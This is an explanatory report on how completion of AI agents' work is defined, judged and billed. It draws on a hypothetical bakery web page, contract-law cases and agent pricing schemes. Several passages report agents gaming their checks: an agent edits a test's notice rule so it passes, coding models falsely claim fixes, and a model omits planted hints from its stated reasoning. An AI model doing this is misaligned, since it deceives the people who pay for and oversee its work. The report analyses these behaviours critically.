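The new wording also affects the notice rule. A customer who orders at 17:30 on Thursday can't collect a cake on Saturday, because the last pickup time that day is only 47.5 hours away. The next pickup time is Tuesday morning. The old form would have accepted Saturday at 18:00, when the shop is shut, so nobody noticed the problem. The agent should raise this before the owner approves the amendment, since she may prefer to shorten the notice period for Saturdays.

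Once she has decided, she should send the agent the complete new list so it doesn't keep working to the old wording. If she had committed to a hidden test by sending its hash to the provider, she would write a new test, send the new hash and keep the old file.

The agent can propose amendments too. Suppose the list requires an order's email to arrive within five minutes, and the shop's mail service sometimes takes eight. The agent can show the owner the delivery times and suggest raising the limit to ten. It must not approve the change itself. Until she answers, the old wording applies and the condition is unmet.

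Tomašev and colleagues expect requesters to change or cancel tasks while agents are working on them. They want contracts to protect the agent's side too, with compensation for cancellation and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events. For a page this small, a short email with the old and new wording of the criteria would be enough. Without it, the owner and the provider might later disagree about whether Tuesday's form had ever been acceptable.

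### Telling an amendment from a moved goal

Whether the owner's request for pickup times is fair depends on when she makes it and how she treats the finished work. If she asks on Wednesday, before the agent has delivered anything, the request is an ordinary amendment. If she asks on Friday, she can fairly accept the page as agreed and order the pickup times as further work. But if she refuses to accept the page until it includes them, then even if the pickup times are a sensible addition, she is unfairly changing the criteria after the work is finished.

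Her reason also matters. Anyone can confirm the problem by opening the draft and ordering a cake for three in the morning, so the provider doesn't have to take her word for it. Her case would be weaker if she had accepted another page with the same fault, or had objected only when the bill arrived. For the agent, the clearest warning sign is an unapproved change that turns a failed check into a passed one, since an agent has much less to gain from making its own test stricter.

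The order limit is a harder case, because hindsight makes it hard for the owner to judge what the agent should have foreseen. She could show her original list to a web developer who doesn't know about the busy Saturday and ask what is missing. If the developer mentions an order limit, a competent agent should probably have raised it. If three developers miss it, the owner has learned something new and can ask for the limit as new work.

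None of the human studies above measured how people judge an agent's work when rejecting it would save them money. To test this, researchers could recruit people who need a small web page, give them a budget and let them keep whatever they don't spend. Everyone would first list their criteria. A random half could later change their list only through recorded amendments, while the other half could judge the page however they liked. Within each half, some people would get their money back if they rejected the page, and the others would pay either way.

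If requesters who could save money by rejecting pages rejected more of them, and recorded amendments reduced the difference, the procedure would be restraining people who were looking for a reason to refuse. If rejections were equally common whether or not money was at stake, learning and hindsight would be better explanations. To separate learning from hindsight, the researchers could tell half the requesters about a problem that arose after launch, then ask everyone whether the agent should have prevented it. The researchers would need about 350 people in each group compared to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejections from 30% to 40%.

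The same experiment could also study the agents. Some of the lists of criteria would contain a test that contradicts the owner's stated purpose, and only half the agents would have a way to propose an amendment. The researchers would count how many agents changed the test, how many worked to pass it, how many narrowed the task and how many reported the contradiction.

Guessing the results would be a poor substitute. Before Tierney and colleagues published their hiring experiment, 194 scientists forecast its results, and 184 predicted that male participants would favour men.

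## How contract law decides whether work was done

Courts have long had to decide whether a builder or a painter finished the job. They developed rules for conditions the parties fix in advance, work that must satisfy the buyer, decisions by outside experts, and changes of mind partway through. Requesters now make the same arrangements with AI agents, and the old cases show how each one works when somebody refuses to pay.

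### Whose contract it is

An AI agent is not a party to any contract, because the law does not treat it as a person who can owe money or go to court. If the bakery owner pays for her page, her contract is with the provider, which uses the agent to do the work. Contract law applies directly to the owner and the provider. It is only an analogy when one agent hands work to another inside the same company, or when the owner and the agent disagree about a task with no money at stake.

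Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviews the terms. Hoffman, a contract scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, describes this as an attribution rule, meaning that the law treats whatever the agent did as done by the company or person who deployed it.

An agent can also act for the owner towards outsiders, for example by buying a web address in her name. This falls under agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) sets out a human agent's duties to be loyal, stay within the authority given and pass on relevant information. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also draws on agency law, along with the economics of delegation. In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, however, Lee (2025) argues that agency law lacks adequate tools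 for "shadow principals", though she would adapt the law rather than abandon it. The bakery's provider, which writes the agent's standing instructions, looks like a candidate for that role. These works mainly address whom an agent serves and whom it can bind, while contract law still decides whether the page is finished.

The rules below are mainly US law, which varies by state. The usual summary is the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which courts often follow but don't have to. Open Casebook's *Breach*, a chapter of an online law textbook, reprints the Restatement's sections on conditions with the official comments and short invented cases.

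Sales of goods fall under a separate statute, the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which is stricter about defects. In *Conwell v. Gray Loon Outdoor Marketing Group, Inc.* (Shepard, 2009), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a custom website was not goods, because the designer had made it for a single customer and continued to host it. The bakery page closely resembles that website, so a court would probably treat it as a service under ordinary contract law.

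The owner's list of criteria also has to be part of the contract. Suppose she agrees on the list with the provider in a chat, then signs the provider's standard terms, which state that they are the whole agreement. Under the parol evidence rule, a complete written agreement overrides earlier understandings on the same subject. Open Casebook's *Performance* includes a harsh example from 1928, *Mitchill v. Lath*. The sellers of a farm orally promised the buyer that they would remove an ugly ice house across the road. The written contract didn't mention the promise, and New York's highest court refused to enforce it. A newer Restatement on consumer contracts protects consumers from standard terms that contradict what a business told them, but the owner is buying for her shop, not as a consumer, so she should attach the list to the contract.

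### Conditions that must occur exactly

Section 224 of the Restatement defines a condition as an uncertain event that must occur before a party's performance becomes due, unless its non-occurrence is excused. Suppose the owner's contract reads, "I will pay $600 only if the email for a test order reaches my inbox by noon on Friday." If no email arrives by then, she does not have to pay the $600.

A condition differs from a promise. In one of the Restatement's examples, a merchant agrees to pay for shipping only if the ship sails directly to Portsmouth, but the ship stops at another port on the way. The shipowner loses the fee, but he owes damages only if he had also promised to sail directly. Similarly, the owner doesn't have to pay because the email is missing, but she can claim for lost cake orders only if the provider promised that orders would arrive.

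New York's highest court applied an express condition strictly in *Oppenheimer & Co. v. Oppenheim, Appel, Dixon & Co.* (1995). Oppenheimer wanted to sublet a floor of a Manhattan office building. The parties had agreed that there would be no sublease "unless and until" Oppenheimer delivered the landlord's written consent to some building work by 25 February 1987. Its lawyer telephoned that day to say that the landlord had consented, but the document arrived 23 days late. A jury found that Oppenheimer had substantially performed and awarded it $1.2 million. The court threw out the award because substantial performance does not satisfy an express condition. By that standard, the provider would not earn the $600 by calling at 11:55 to say that the email is on its way.

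Courts can soften a condition. If the wording is doubtful, § 227 generally favours the reading that spares people from losing their pay after they have relied on the deal. "The email should arrive by noon on Friday" sounds more like a promise than a condition, so a late email would entitle the owner to damages but wouldn't cancel the whole fee. Under § 229, a court may also excuse a clear condition if enforcing it would cause a disproportionate loss, provided the condition was not a material part of the exchange. In the Restatement's example, a court may excuse a contractor who finishes repairs one day after the 1 October deadline. It might likewise excuse an email that arrives ten minutes late. A court couldn't excuse a page that sends no emails, because the owner is paying for a page that takes orders.

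An example in the Restatement shows the difference between a success criterion and the evidence used to check it. An insurance policy covers theft from a safe only if force leaves visible marks on every door the burglar uses. A burglar picks the lock on the outer door without leaving marks, then breaks the lock on the inner door. If the marks matter only as evidence that a burglary really happened, other good evidence is enough, and the insurer must pay.

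The owner's contract could raise the same problem. Suppose payment depends on a test script reporting a pass, and the script fails a working page because it looks for a button labelled "Order now". If the pass is the condition for payment, the provider gets nothing. If the pass is only evidence that orders arrive, the provider can prove that they do in another way and collect the fee. The owner can settle this with a sentence stating whether the script's result is final or either side may challenge it with a real order.

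### The wrong brand of pipe

Most contracts for work don't make every detail an express condition. In *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v Kent*, Cardozo (1921) explained what happens when a builder gets such a detail wrong. The contract for a country house, built for about $77,000, required wrought-iron pipe made in Reading, Pennsylvania. Through a subcontractor's oversight, much of the pipe came from other factories. Nobody noticed until the owner had lived there for months. By then most of the pipe was inside the walls, and replacing it would have meant demolishing large parts of the house. The architect refused to issue the final certificate, and the owner withheld the last $3,483.46.

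The builder offered to prove that the other pipe was the same in quality, appearance, cost and market value. New York's highest court ruled for the builder by four votes to three. Cardozo weighed the purpose of the requirement and the reason for the mistake against the harshness of enforcing the exact terms. An owner can normally deduct the cost of fixing a defect. Here that cost was far out of proportion to any benefit, so this owner could deduct only the difference in the house's value, which was little or nothing.

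McLaughlin's dissent argues for the requester. He noted that at most about two-fifths of the pipe was of the right brand, and that the owner "had a right to contract for what he wanted", even on a whim. Under the majority's rule, parties can make a brand of pipe an express condition, but they must do so in clear words.

Suppose the bakery page works, but one of its twelve photographs shows another baker's cake. Under Cardozo's rule, the provider has substantially performed. If a new photograph costs $20, the owner owes $580. If the page instead loses orders, the failure is material, and the provider can't collect the fee under the contract, although it might recover something for any benefit the owner kept.

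A court might be less lenient about a web page than about a house, because a photograph can be replaced without demolishing anything. Cardozo thought strictness was harsher when the work had become part of someone's land than when the buyer could return it. English courts were becoming more lenient at the time, as New York's were, and Cardozo cites a 1916 English decision in support.

Cardozo was lenient only towards mistakes that were trivial and unintentional. Someone who departs from the contract deliberately "must accept the penalty of his transgression". This rule is hard to apply when an agent changes the minimum notice in its test from 48 hours to 24. If the law treats the agent's actions as the provider's, then the provider changed the test, but it is unclear whether it did so deliberately when none of its staff knew.

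An agent's logs may not settle a contract dispute. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, distinguishes a record of what an agent did from a trustworthy account of why. Companies are getting good at recording an agent's instructions, authority and tool calls, but a trustworthy account of its reasons may not exist. Hoffman cites 2025 Anthropic research in which planted hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, but the model mentioned the hints in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. An agent asked to explain its actions months later composes a new answer, which can differ from one day to the next. Hoffman has drafted a clause that would bar such explanations as evidence of what a contract means, except in disputes about fraud or the agent's authority.

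In the bakery's case, the transcript would show that the agent edited the test. A court deciding whether the default was wilful would do better to examine what the provider's staff knew. If they knew that their agent often edited tests and still gave it write access, the argument for wilful default would be much stronger.

### Goods and the chance to fix them

Buyers of goods have more power to refuse. Under *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-601*, the state's version of a standard UCC rule, a buyer may reject a delivery if it fails "in any respect" to match the contract. She may also accept all of it, or keep some units and reject the rest. If the owner orders 500 cake boxes and they arrive in the wrong shade of green, she can generally send them all back.

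Whether a court treats software as goods can therefore change the result. *Conwell* discusses an earlier Indiana case in which a court treated ready-made software modules as goods, partly because both sides had assumed they were. An off-the-shelf ordering program might have to match its contract in every respect, while a page an agent builds for one shop needs to match only in substance.

A seller's right to cure, or fix the defect, softens the strict rule. Under UCC 2-508, a seller whose goods the buyer has rejected can usually replace them if the delivery deadline hasn't passed. The common law works similarly. Under § 237 of the Restatement, a material failure suspends the other side's duty to pay, and ends that duty only if the failure is still uncured when time runs out. If a provider delivers a broken page on Wednesday and the deadline is Friday, it can still repair the page and collect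 the fee.

The right to cure also makes it risky to give the wrong reason for a rejection. In one Restatement example, a buyer rejects defective goods for an inadequate reason, so the seller doesn't fix the real defects. The buyer can't later use those defects to justify the rejection. If the owner rejects the page because of its colours and mentions the missing emails only when the provider sues, she may lose her best argument. This rule discourages requesters from rejecting work first and looking for reasons afterwards.

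### When the buyer has to be satisfied

If payment depends on the buyer's satisfaction, courts that follow § 228 of the Restatement prefer to ask whether a reasonable person in the buyer's position would be satisfied, when that is practical to determine. Otherwise, the test is whether the buyer is honestly satisfied.

In *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.*, Posner (1983) applied the reasonable-person test to a factory wall. Morin had put up aluminium siding on an extension to a Chevrolet plant in Indiana. General Motors rejected it because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle, and the main contractor refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000. The contract gave General Motors the final decision on "artistic effect" and acceptability, but Morin won. This wording came from standard forms, and the contract specified a cheap, unpainted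 finish that is often uneven. There was also evidence that the replacement siding, which General Motors accepted, had the same unevenness.

According to Posner, the test approximates what the parties would have agreed to if they had foreseen the dispute, and isn't meant to protect weaker parties. Morin would have charged more to accept the risk of an unreasonable rejection, and General Motors had little reason to pay extra for a perfect-looking factory. He added that an unreasonable rejection would have been proper if the parties had really intended to allow one.

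A portrait is different, as *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878) shows. A seller had offered a man an enlarged picture of his dead daughter, which an artist would make from a small photograph. By the father's account, he didn't have to take the picture or pay for it unless it was "perfectly satisfactory" to him. He disliked the result and never explained clearly why. The seller sent it back to the artist for changes, but the father refused to look at the new version until the trial, when he found the same faults. The seller's lawyers argued that a vendor should have reasonable time to replace defective merchandise. The Michigan Supreme Court, in an opinion by Marston, ruled for the father. Even if the picture was excellent and he ought to have liked it, the agreement gave only him the right to decide.

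The bakery page combines both cases. Other people can judge whether it takes orders and whether customers can read it, so a satisfaction clause would probably let the owner reject those parts only on reasonable grounds. Its look is closer to the portrait, though a provider could argue that a page for selling cakes is commercial work and that any reasonable shopkeeper would accept it. The owner could avoid that argument by writing that the design must please her personally, even if her reasons seem unreasonable to others. A provider that expects customers to be hard to please would charge more to accept that term.

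Without a satisfaction clause, she is in a weaker position, because a page that meets the four design conditions on her list may fulfill the contract even if she thinks it doesn't suit the shop.

Under a taste clause, the customer's dissatisfaction has to be honest, so she can't reject a page she likes because she has overspent this month. But her claim to be dissatisfied is hard to disprove when she doesn't have to explain it, as the father in *Gibson* didn't. The provider would need outside evidence, such as a message to a friend praising the page.

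### When an expert has to certify the work

Construction contracts often make payment depend on an architect's or engineer's certificate. In a series of Restatement examples, a contractor repairs a building for $20,000, payable when the owner's architect is satisfied and issues a certificate. The right-hand column of the table gives possible equivalents for an AI model that judges the bakery page.

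| What the architect does | Does the contractor get paid? | Possible equivalent for a model judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is honestly dissatisfied, though other experts find the work satisfactory | No | It tests the page and applies the list more strictly than most people would |
| Admits to being satisfied but withholds the certificate | Yes | It reaches a verdict of "met", but a software fault blocks the notice |
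| Makes no proper inspection and gives no reasons | Yes, if the architect ought reasonably to have been satisfied | It fails the page without placing a test order |
| Makes a gross mistake about the facts | Yes, if the architect ought reasonably to have been satisfied | It looks for the email in the wrong inbox |
| Refuses because the owner persuaded the architect to | Yes | The owner secretly instructs it to fail the page |

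In the first row, the contractor loses even if the architect's dissatisfaction is unreasonable, because both parties agreed to accept an honest judgement. This gives them a final decision, though it will sometimes be wrong. The contractor must also ask for the certificate, since no payment is due until the architect has had the chance to issue it. But a contractor who is refused the certificate can sometimes still recover payment, as the builder did in *Jacob & Youngs* after the architect withheld it because of the pipe.

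The parties can apply much of this to a model judge. Claude Code's /goal evaluator reads the conversation but opens no files, which would be an inadequate inspection for an architect. But if the owner and provider agreed to that procedure, neither could fairly complain that the evaluator followed it. The honesty requirement is harder to apply, because nobody can usefully ask whether a model sincerely disliked the page. The contract would have to name the model, the evidence it must examine and the mistakes that would cancel its verdict. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest something similar for the experts in their contracts, whose assessments can stay binding unless specified new evidence reopens them.

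In all five examples, the architect refuses to issue a certificate. The owner also needs protection from a judge that wrongly passes a page, so her contract should state how long she has to report a fault after the verdict.

### What the parties left out

If a contract doesn't cover an event, a court may supply a reasonable term. Many scholars have assumed that the rest of the document offers little help, which leaves judges to rely on standard rules or their own preferences. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested this assumption in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took real contracts and hid a term the parties had negotiated, usually one about what happens if a certain event occurs. Readers saw the rest of the contract and a scenario in which the hidden term would matter, then predicted the term's content.

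Lay people were right about a contract's hidden term about half the time, twice the rate of chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and language models 88%. The models also did well on more than 100 further contracts. About two-thirds of their success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. They were nearly always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, and right about 60% of the time when it was unusual.

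Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat such predictions as evidence that either side can contest. They also propose "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties agree on a model in advance. The owner and her provider could agree to use one to settle points the list doesn't cover, which would be faster than asking a judge.

The experiment supports that less strongly than the 88% suggests. The parties had thought about the hidden terms and drafted the rest of the contract to fit them, so the remaining text may contain clues that would be missing if they had never considered those terms. Arbel and Hoffman think their result probably extends to many terms the parties never drafted, but the experiment didn't test this directly. An eight-item list for a web page also gives a model much less text to work from than a commercial contract does. And the readers already knew which event had caused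 the trouble. A model can easily predict that the owner would have wanted an order limit once thirty customers have ordered cakes for the same Saturday, but an agent building the page would have to anticipate that problem before it happened.

### Changing the deal after work begins

*Conwell* also shows what happens when a client asks for more work. Gray Loon, a marketing firm, built a website for clients who sold novelty packages of one-square-inch plots of land in each of the fifty states. The clients paid the full price of about $8,500, which included a few minor changes that nobody wrote down. In April 2004, they asked by telephone for further changes, such as letting customers pay in two instalments. Nobody mentioned a price. When the firm had finished, the clients said they no longer wanted the instalment option, and the firm billed them $5,224.50.

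They argued that there was no written change to the contract and no agreed price. Shepard held that the request was a new deal, separate from the finished one, and that they had to pay. They had asked for the work without asking what it would cost, and their representative later raised no objection to the bill. The result would probably have been different if the original contract had still been running and had required written change orders. In an earlier Indiana case, a subcontractor whose contract had such a clause couldn't collect for extra work done without a written order.

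If the bakery owner asks for a list of pickup times after accepting the page, she is ordering new work, and she may owe a reasonable price for it even if she changes her mind once the agent has built it. If she asks while the agent is still working, she is modifying the existing contract, so both sides have to agree and each should get something from the change. Courts have traditionally refused to enforce a promise to do more work for the same pay, though § 89 of the Restatement allows fair adjustments to circumstances the parties did not expect. Extending the deadline in exchange for the extra work would normally be enough.

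The owner doesn't need the provider's agreement to waive a condition that protects her. She can, for example, promise to pay even though the emails take eight minutes instead of five. Payment then becomes due, but she doesn't necessarily give up her other rights. In a Restatement example, a landlord has to clear some property from a building before the tenant owes rent, and the tenant agrees to pay although some of it is still there. He now owes the rent, but the landlord still has to remove the rest. Likewise, if the provider also promised five-minute emails, it must still speed them up or compensate her. A promise alone can waive only minor conditions. If she said she would pay for a page that takes no orders at all, a court might not hold her to it.

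Section 45 covers offers in which only one side makes a promise. Suppose the owner posts an offer of $600 for the first page that passes her eight checks. No provider has to start or finish the work. But once a provider has begun, she can't withdraw the offer, and adding a ninth check would amount to withdrawing it. She still owes nothing until a page passes. The Restatement's example is a house painter, who might spend days on the job and then find the offer withdrawn. With agents, a dozen providers could begin within a minute. The owner would almost immediately lose her freedom to change the checks, to protect the very small amount of work each provider had done. She would do better to test her checks on a draft before posting them.

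### Getting in the way

Under § 245 of the Restatement, a party whose breach contributes materially to the failure of a condition of its own duty can't use that failure to avoid the duty. In one example, a house buyer must go through with the purchase only if a bank approves a mortgage. If the buyer makes no reasonable effort to get approval and the bank turns the application down, the buyer is liable to the seller unless the buyer can show that the bank would have refused anyway.

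Suppose the owner never gives the agent access to the shop's mail account, so the test email can't arrive. If she had a duty to provide that access, the missing email doesn't excuse her from paying, but the provider would have to subtract whatever it saved by not finishing the work. If connecting the account would have cost the provider $40, she owes $560 of the $600.

English law now differs. Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court rules no deemed fulfilment of conditions precedent in English law* (2025) reports that the UK Supreme Court held on 12 November 2025, in *King Crude Carriers*, that English law does not treat a condition as met merely because the paying party wrongfully prevented it. Buyers of three tankers had agreed to pay 10% deposits into an escrow account, in which a third party holds the money. According to Steamship Mutual's *Deposit Denied*, the deposits were due once the account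 was confirmed open, and both sides had to supply documents for the account. The buyers' breach prevented that condition from being met, and the sellers claimed the deposits as a debt.

Under English law, the parties must still cooperate, a duty that Hausfeld's *King Crude* calls uncontroversial. If one breaches this duty, the other can claim only damages, as Bushell's *Supreme Court finds there is no principle in English law* explains. A provider suing the bakery owner in England would therefore have to prove what her breach had cost it, and couldn't just demand the $600. If the page had other faults and would have failed anyway, the breach might have cost the provider nothing.

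### Choosing a standard and a judge

Courts mostly enforce whichever method the parties chose beforehand, whether that is a written test, the buyer's verdict or an outside expert. The wording of a single criterion can change both the standard and who decides whether it was met, as the following versions for the bakery page show.

| Wording in the contract | What a US court would probably ask |
| --- | --- |
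| "The photographs show my own cakes." | Do they, apart from any trivial and innocent slip? |
| "I pay only if every photograph shows one of my own cakes." | Does every photograph show one? |
| "I must be satisfied with how the page takes orders." | Would a reasonable shopkeeper be satisfied? |
| "The design must please me, however unreasonable I am." | Is she honestly displeased? |
| "A designer we both name must approve the design." | Did the designer inspect it and give an honest opinion? |

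This is looser than contract-first decomposition because the owner can delegate work that nobody can verify precisely, as long as the contract states whose opinion counts. It is stricter than letting the requester decide everything at the end, because an owner who wants the right to reject work unreasonably must reserve that right before work starts.

The duty of good faith applies to every version. A buyer with the final word must decide honestly, and neither side may corrupt the expert or obstruct the test. These duties matter most when the written standard is vague, because a dishonest party can exploit it more easily.

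The provider's terms may give the owner less protection than these rules suggest. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) proposes that providers warrant an agent's work to the same professional standard as work by people. But another firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), reports that providers still accept minimal risk for what their agents produce.

### How an agent differs from a builder

Many of these rules protect people from losing their pay after months of work. An agent earns no wage, and its provider may lose only a few dollars' worth of computing on a rejected page, so courts have less reason to excuse the provider from a strict condition. Withholding the fee also gives the agent no reason to be careful. Withholding it can influence only the provider, which may respond by improving the agent or raising its prices.

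The case for substantial performance is also weaker when work is easy to redo. Cardozo excused the wrong pipe because replacing it would have meant tearing down much of the house, but an agent can replace a photograph in minutes. For most agent work, the rule for sales of goods is probably better, since it lets the buyer insist on every written detail and gives the seller a chance to fix what is wrong. Retries need a limit, because each one gives a bad page another chance to pass the check. The owner should allow two or three repairs, vary the test each time and ask what the agent changed.

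Digital work also makes a dishonest rejection more profitable. The father in *Gibson* went without the picture he refused, but the bakery owner could reject the page, keep a copy of its code and publish it a month later. A right to reject on grounds of taste should come with a duty to stop using the work.

The greatest difficulty is the cost of going to court, which makes a lawsuit impractical for a job as small as a $600 page. Gray Loon sent its $5,224.50 bill in 2004, and the Indiana Supreme Court decided the case in 2009, after two lower courts had ruled. Property, intangible (2009), a blog on intellectual property law, quotes a concurring opinion that the amount in dispute "surely is dwarfed by the cost of this litigation".

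AI may make it easier to complain. Hoffman, in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, describes a New York tenant whose landlord raised her rent from $1,389 to $1,395 after she complained about broken laundry machines. She had ChatGPT draft a letter that cited the city's rent rules and accused the landlord of retaliation, and she got the machines fixed. The bakery owner could write a similar letter about her missing emails with little effort. But a provider that already has her $600 can ignore the letter, and she would again have to decide whether to sue.

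## Disputes over payment for agents' work

A lawsuit costs far more than most jobs an agent does, so the party that runs the billing usually decides whether a job was finished. Some providers of customer-service agents charge per resolved case and count the cases with their own software. Others charge for the agent's effort and leave the customer to ask for a refund if the work fails.

### Agents sold by the resolved case

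Suppose the bakery owner adds Fin, an agent that answers shoppers' questions, to her page. A shopper asks whether he can collect a cake on Sunday. Fin tells him he can, although the shop is shut on Sundays. He closes the window without replying, and the owner owes $0.99.

Fin is an AI agent from the company formerly called Intercom. The company's price guide, Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, distinguishes a confirmed resolution, in which the shopper writes, for example, "Ok thanks", from an assumed one, in which the shopper leaves without asking for more help. The company charges the same for both. A shopper who leaves in frustration counts as an assumed resolution unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. When a business uses Fin with another company's helpdesk software, Fin treats 24 hours of silence as a resolution.

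The business pays nothing if Fin only returned a greeting, or if Fin asked a clarifying question and the shopper never answered. If the shopper comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Fin's provider removes the charge. The business still pays if the shopper telephones the shop instead.

According to Sher's guide, a business never pays if the shopper asks for a human at any point. But the guide also describes a setting that makes Fin collect more details from the shopper. With that setting on, the business does pay if the shopper asks for a human and then stops replying without giving those details.

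Since 12 March 2026, Intercom has charged for "outcomes", which include more than resolutions. Its *Understanding Fin outcomes* explains that a business now also pays $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the business designed to end with a handoff to a person. This is reasonable, since the business chose that ending in advance. Charging for sales outcomes is more awkward because Fin decides whether a potential buyer meets the business's criteria, and Intercom earns $9.99 if the buyer qualifies and $0.99 if not.

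Under rules that Zendesk, a competitor, introduced on 18 May 2026, a language model evaluates the conversation after the shopper has gone 72 hours without following up. If the model finds that the agent resolved the request satisfactorily, the case is a "verified resolution" and the business pays. Otherwise it is a "contained resolution" and is free. The Sunday shopper's silence would not be enough by itself to trigger a charge, though the model might still count the request as resolved if it wasn't given the shop's opening hours.

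Zendesk runs a model that evaluates AI agents' work and gets paid when the model returns a pass. The model has no public track record, and Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives no error rate for it. The model reads only the text of the conversation, so an agent that writes "I've cancelled your order" could pass even if the order still stands.

The same announcement changed how Zendesk calculates the share of conversations its agents resolve. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 10 are small talk, 30 go to a person, 20 are contained and 40 are verified. The old formula gave a resolution rate of 40%. The new one also counts contained conversations, so it gives 60%, but the business still pays only for the 40 verified ones. Zendesk acknowledged that customers had found it hard to tell which statuses led to a charge, and a manager who compares the new rate with the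 invoice could easily be confused again.

Other providers avoid the problem by not charging for results. Kustomer's *Service-specific and other supplemental terms* set a charge for every AI conversation with at least one exchange of messages.

| Agent | What the business pays for | Who decides | Effect of a shopper's silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fin | Resolutions and other outcomes | The provider's software | Counts as a resolution if Fin has given an answer |
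| Zendesk | Verified resolutions | A language model that Zendesk runs | Leads to a review after 72 hours |
| Kustomer | Conversations | Nobody has to judge the result | None |

### Contesting a charge

A business that uses Intercom's Fin agent can look up each conversation it was charged for. If it thinks a charge is wrong, *Understand how billing works on contract* directs it to Intercom's billing team. Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) make fees non-refundable unless the agreement expressly provides otherwise, and require arbitration instead of a jury trial.

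The terms also include a warranty that the service will substantially match its documentation, which includes the company's help pages. A business could argue that charging for cases outside the published definition breaks this warranty. It would have to complain within 30 days of noticing the problem. The company would then have to correct the fault or, if that is impracticable, either side could end the subscription and the company would refund prepaid fees for the remaining term. These remedies are poorly suited to a business that wants a $0.99 charge refunded.

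Zendesk (2025) lets customers dispute an invoice in good faith before payment is due, or within 30 days of the invoice if they pay immediately, so a business has to check its cases promptly. Both companies generally cap their liability at 12 months' fees. They also exclude claims for lost profits, so the bakery owner couldn't recover the price of a cake she failed to sell.

In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's public forum, a customer called bosbeest (2025) reported that Fin had taken part in 40 support tickets over four weeks and marked 16 as resolved. By bosbeest's count, 9 of the 16 were not resolved, which would leave 7 real resolutions, or 17.5% of the tickets instead of 40%. (The post gives 12.5%, which is apparently an arithmetic slip.) At $0.99 each, the 16 charges come to $15.84, or $2.26 for each of the 7 real resolutions.

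bosbeest believed that money was no longer the issue. At an event on 21 May, Intercom had announced that it would not charge for a case if an employee of the business replied after Fin. Within weeks the company told bosbeest on the forum that this was a mistake. The charge depended on whether the shopper had asked for more help, and an employee's reply made no difference. bosbeest answered that the rule had been on a huge slide beside the company's chief product officer. Intercom apologised for the error but kept charging by the old rule.

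The abandoned rule also had a weakness, which bosbeest suspected the company had realised. A business could have avoided every charge by having an employee add "Anything else?" after each of Fin's answers. Under the rule Intercom kept, the business pays for shoppers who give up. Both rules base the charge on an action or inaction that can benefit one side whether or not the shopper got help.

This is one customer's reading of 16 tickets, and nobody independent checked it. Reliable accounts of payment disputes over agents' work are scarce, and most of what exists is one-sided complaints. The small sums probably explain much of the scarcity, since the nine contested tickets were worth $8.91 in total. Arbitration is also usually private, so a ruling may never become public.

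### Agents that charge for effort

Companies often charge for the work their coding and general-purpose agents do. Replit, whose agent builds apps, prices paid work by the complexity of the request and records a checkpoint when the agent completes the work. Replit describes this as paying for completed tasks, but users may already have paid for a feature when they find that it doesn't work.

Suppose each attempt at a repair costs $4 and has an independent 40% chance of working. The user will spend an average of $10 to get one that works, plus the time needed to test each attempt. If the attempts all fail for the same reason, the cost will keep rising until the user gives up or runs out of credit.

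In *Urgent*, a refund request on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's Antigravity reports spending three hours on one problem, first with Claude and then with Gemini 3.1. Both models repeatedly and falsely claimed to have fixed it, although the user had told them to test the code before delivering it, and the user's paid credits ran out. Each false report led to another paid attempt, so these reports cost more than those in most of the studies of agents' reports.

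In *Where is the refund policy for bugs the agent creates*, a Replit user complains about paying the agent to fix a bug it had caused. The app had shown a white screen for three days. When the user asked for compensation, they were told to look at the billing page. Both posts illustrate how such disputes arise, but neither includes the company's side or the agent's transcript, so it is unclear who was right.

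Some providers do return credits, after their own staff have looked at the work:

- Viktor's *Refunds for a failed or incorrect run* tells customers that the company can often return credits if a task failed or produced clearly broken results. The customer has to find the run, note what it cost and confirm what went wrong. The refund covers credits, not necessarily the money paid for them.
- Manus' *How can I apply for a credits refund* asks for a link to the task, so that support staff can verify "the technical error or unsatisfactory result". Manus began cancelling and refunding some subscriptions in August 2026, according to Manus' *Service change overview*, so this rule may not last.

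A bakery page that works but looks like a bank's would count as "unsatisfactory" but probably not as "clearly broken". The provider decides in both cases, as it does for Fin, but here the customer has already paid and has to start the process.

### What law firms advise

Larger customers can negotiate better terms, and law firms have begun to suggest some. Most of the advice below is for the buyer's side.

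Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), which leans towards customers, objects that standard software subscriptions promise only that a service will be available. Under Intercom's *Service Level Agreement*, for example, a business can end the service and recover prepaid fees if Fin misses its availability target in two consecutive months. An agent that was always available would meet the target even if all its answers were wrong. Faegre Drinker proposes adding measures such as error rates and turnaround times. Alternatively, the vendor can run the agent itself and sell the finished service, remaining responsible for its quality. The firm also wants buyers to count the time their staff spend checking the agent's work. If an agent saves ten minutes per invoice but staff need six minutes to review the result, the net saving is four minutes.

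Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) mainly advises companies that hire a contractor to install agents. The firm suggests testing the agent on an agreed set of cases with a required accuracy, because an agent can behave differently each time and one successful demonstration proves little.

A test with more cases is less likely to give the wrong result. Suppose the contract requires 90% of the answers to be right. An agent that is right only 85% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing a test with 20 cases, but only about a 3% chance with 200. The larger test also protects the provider, since an agent that is right 95% of the time would fail the smaller test about 8% of the time and the larger one almost never.

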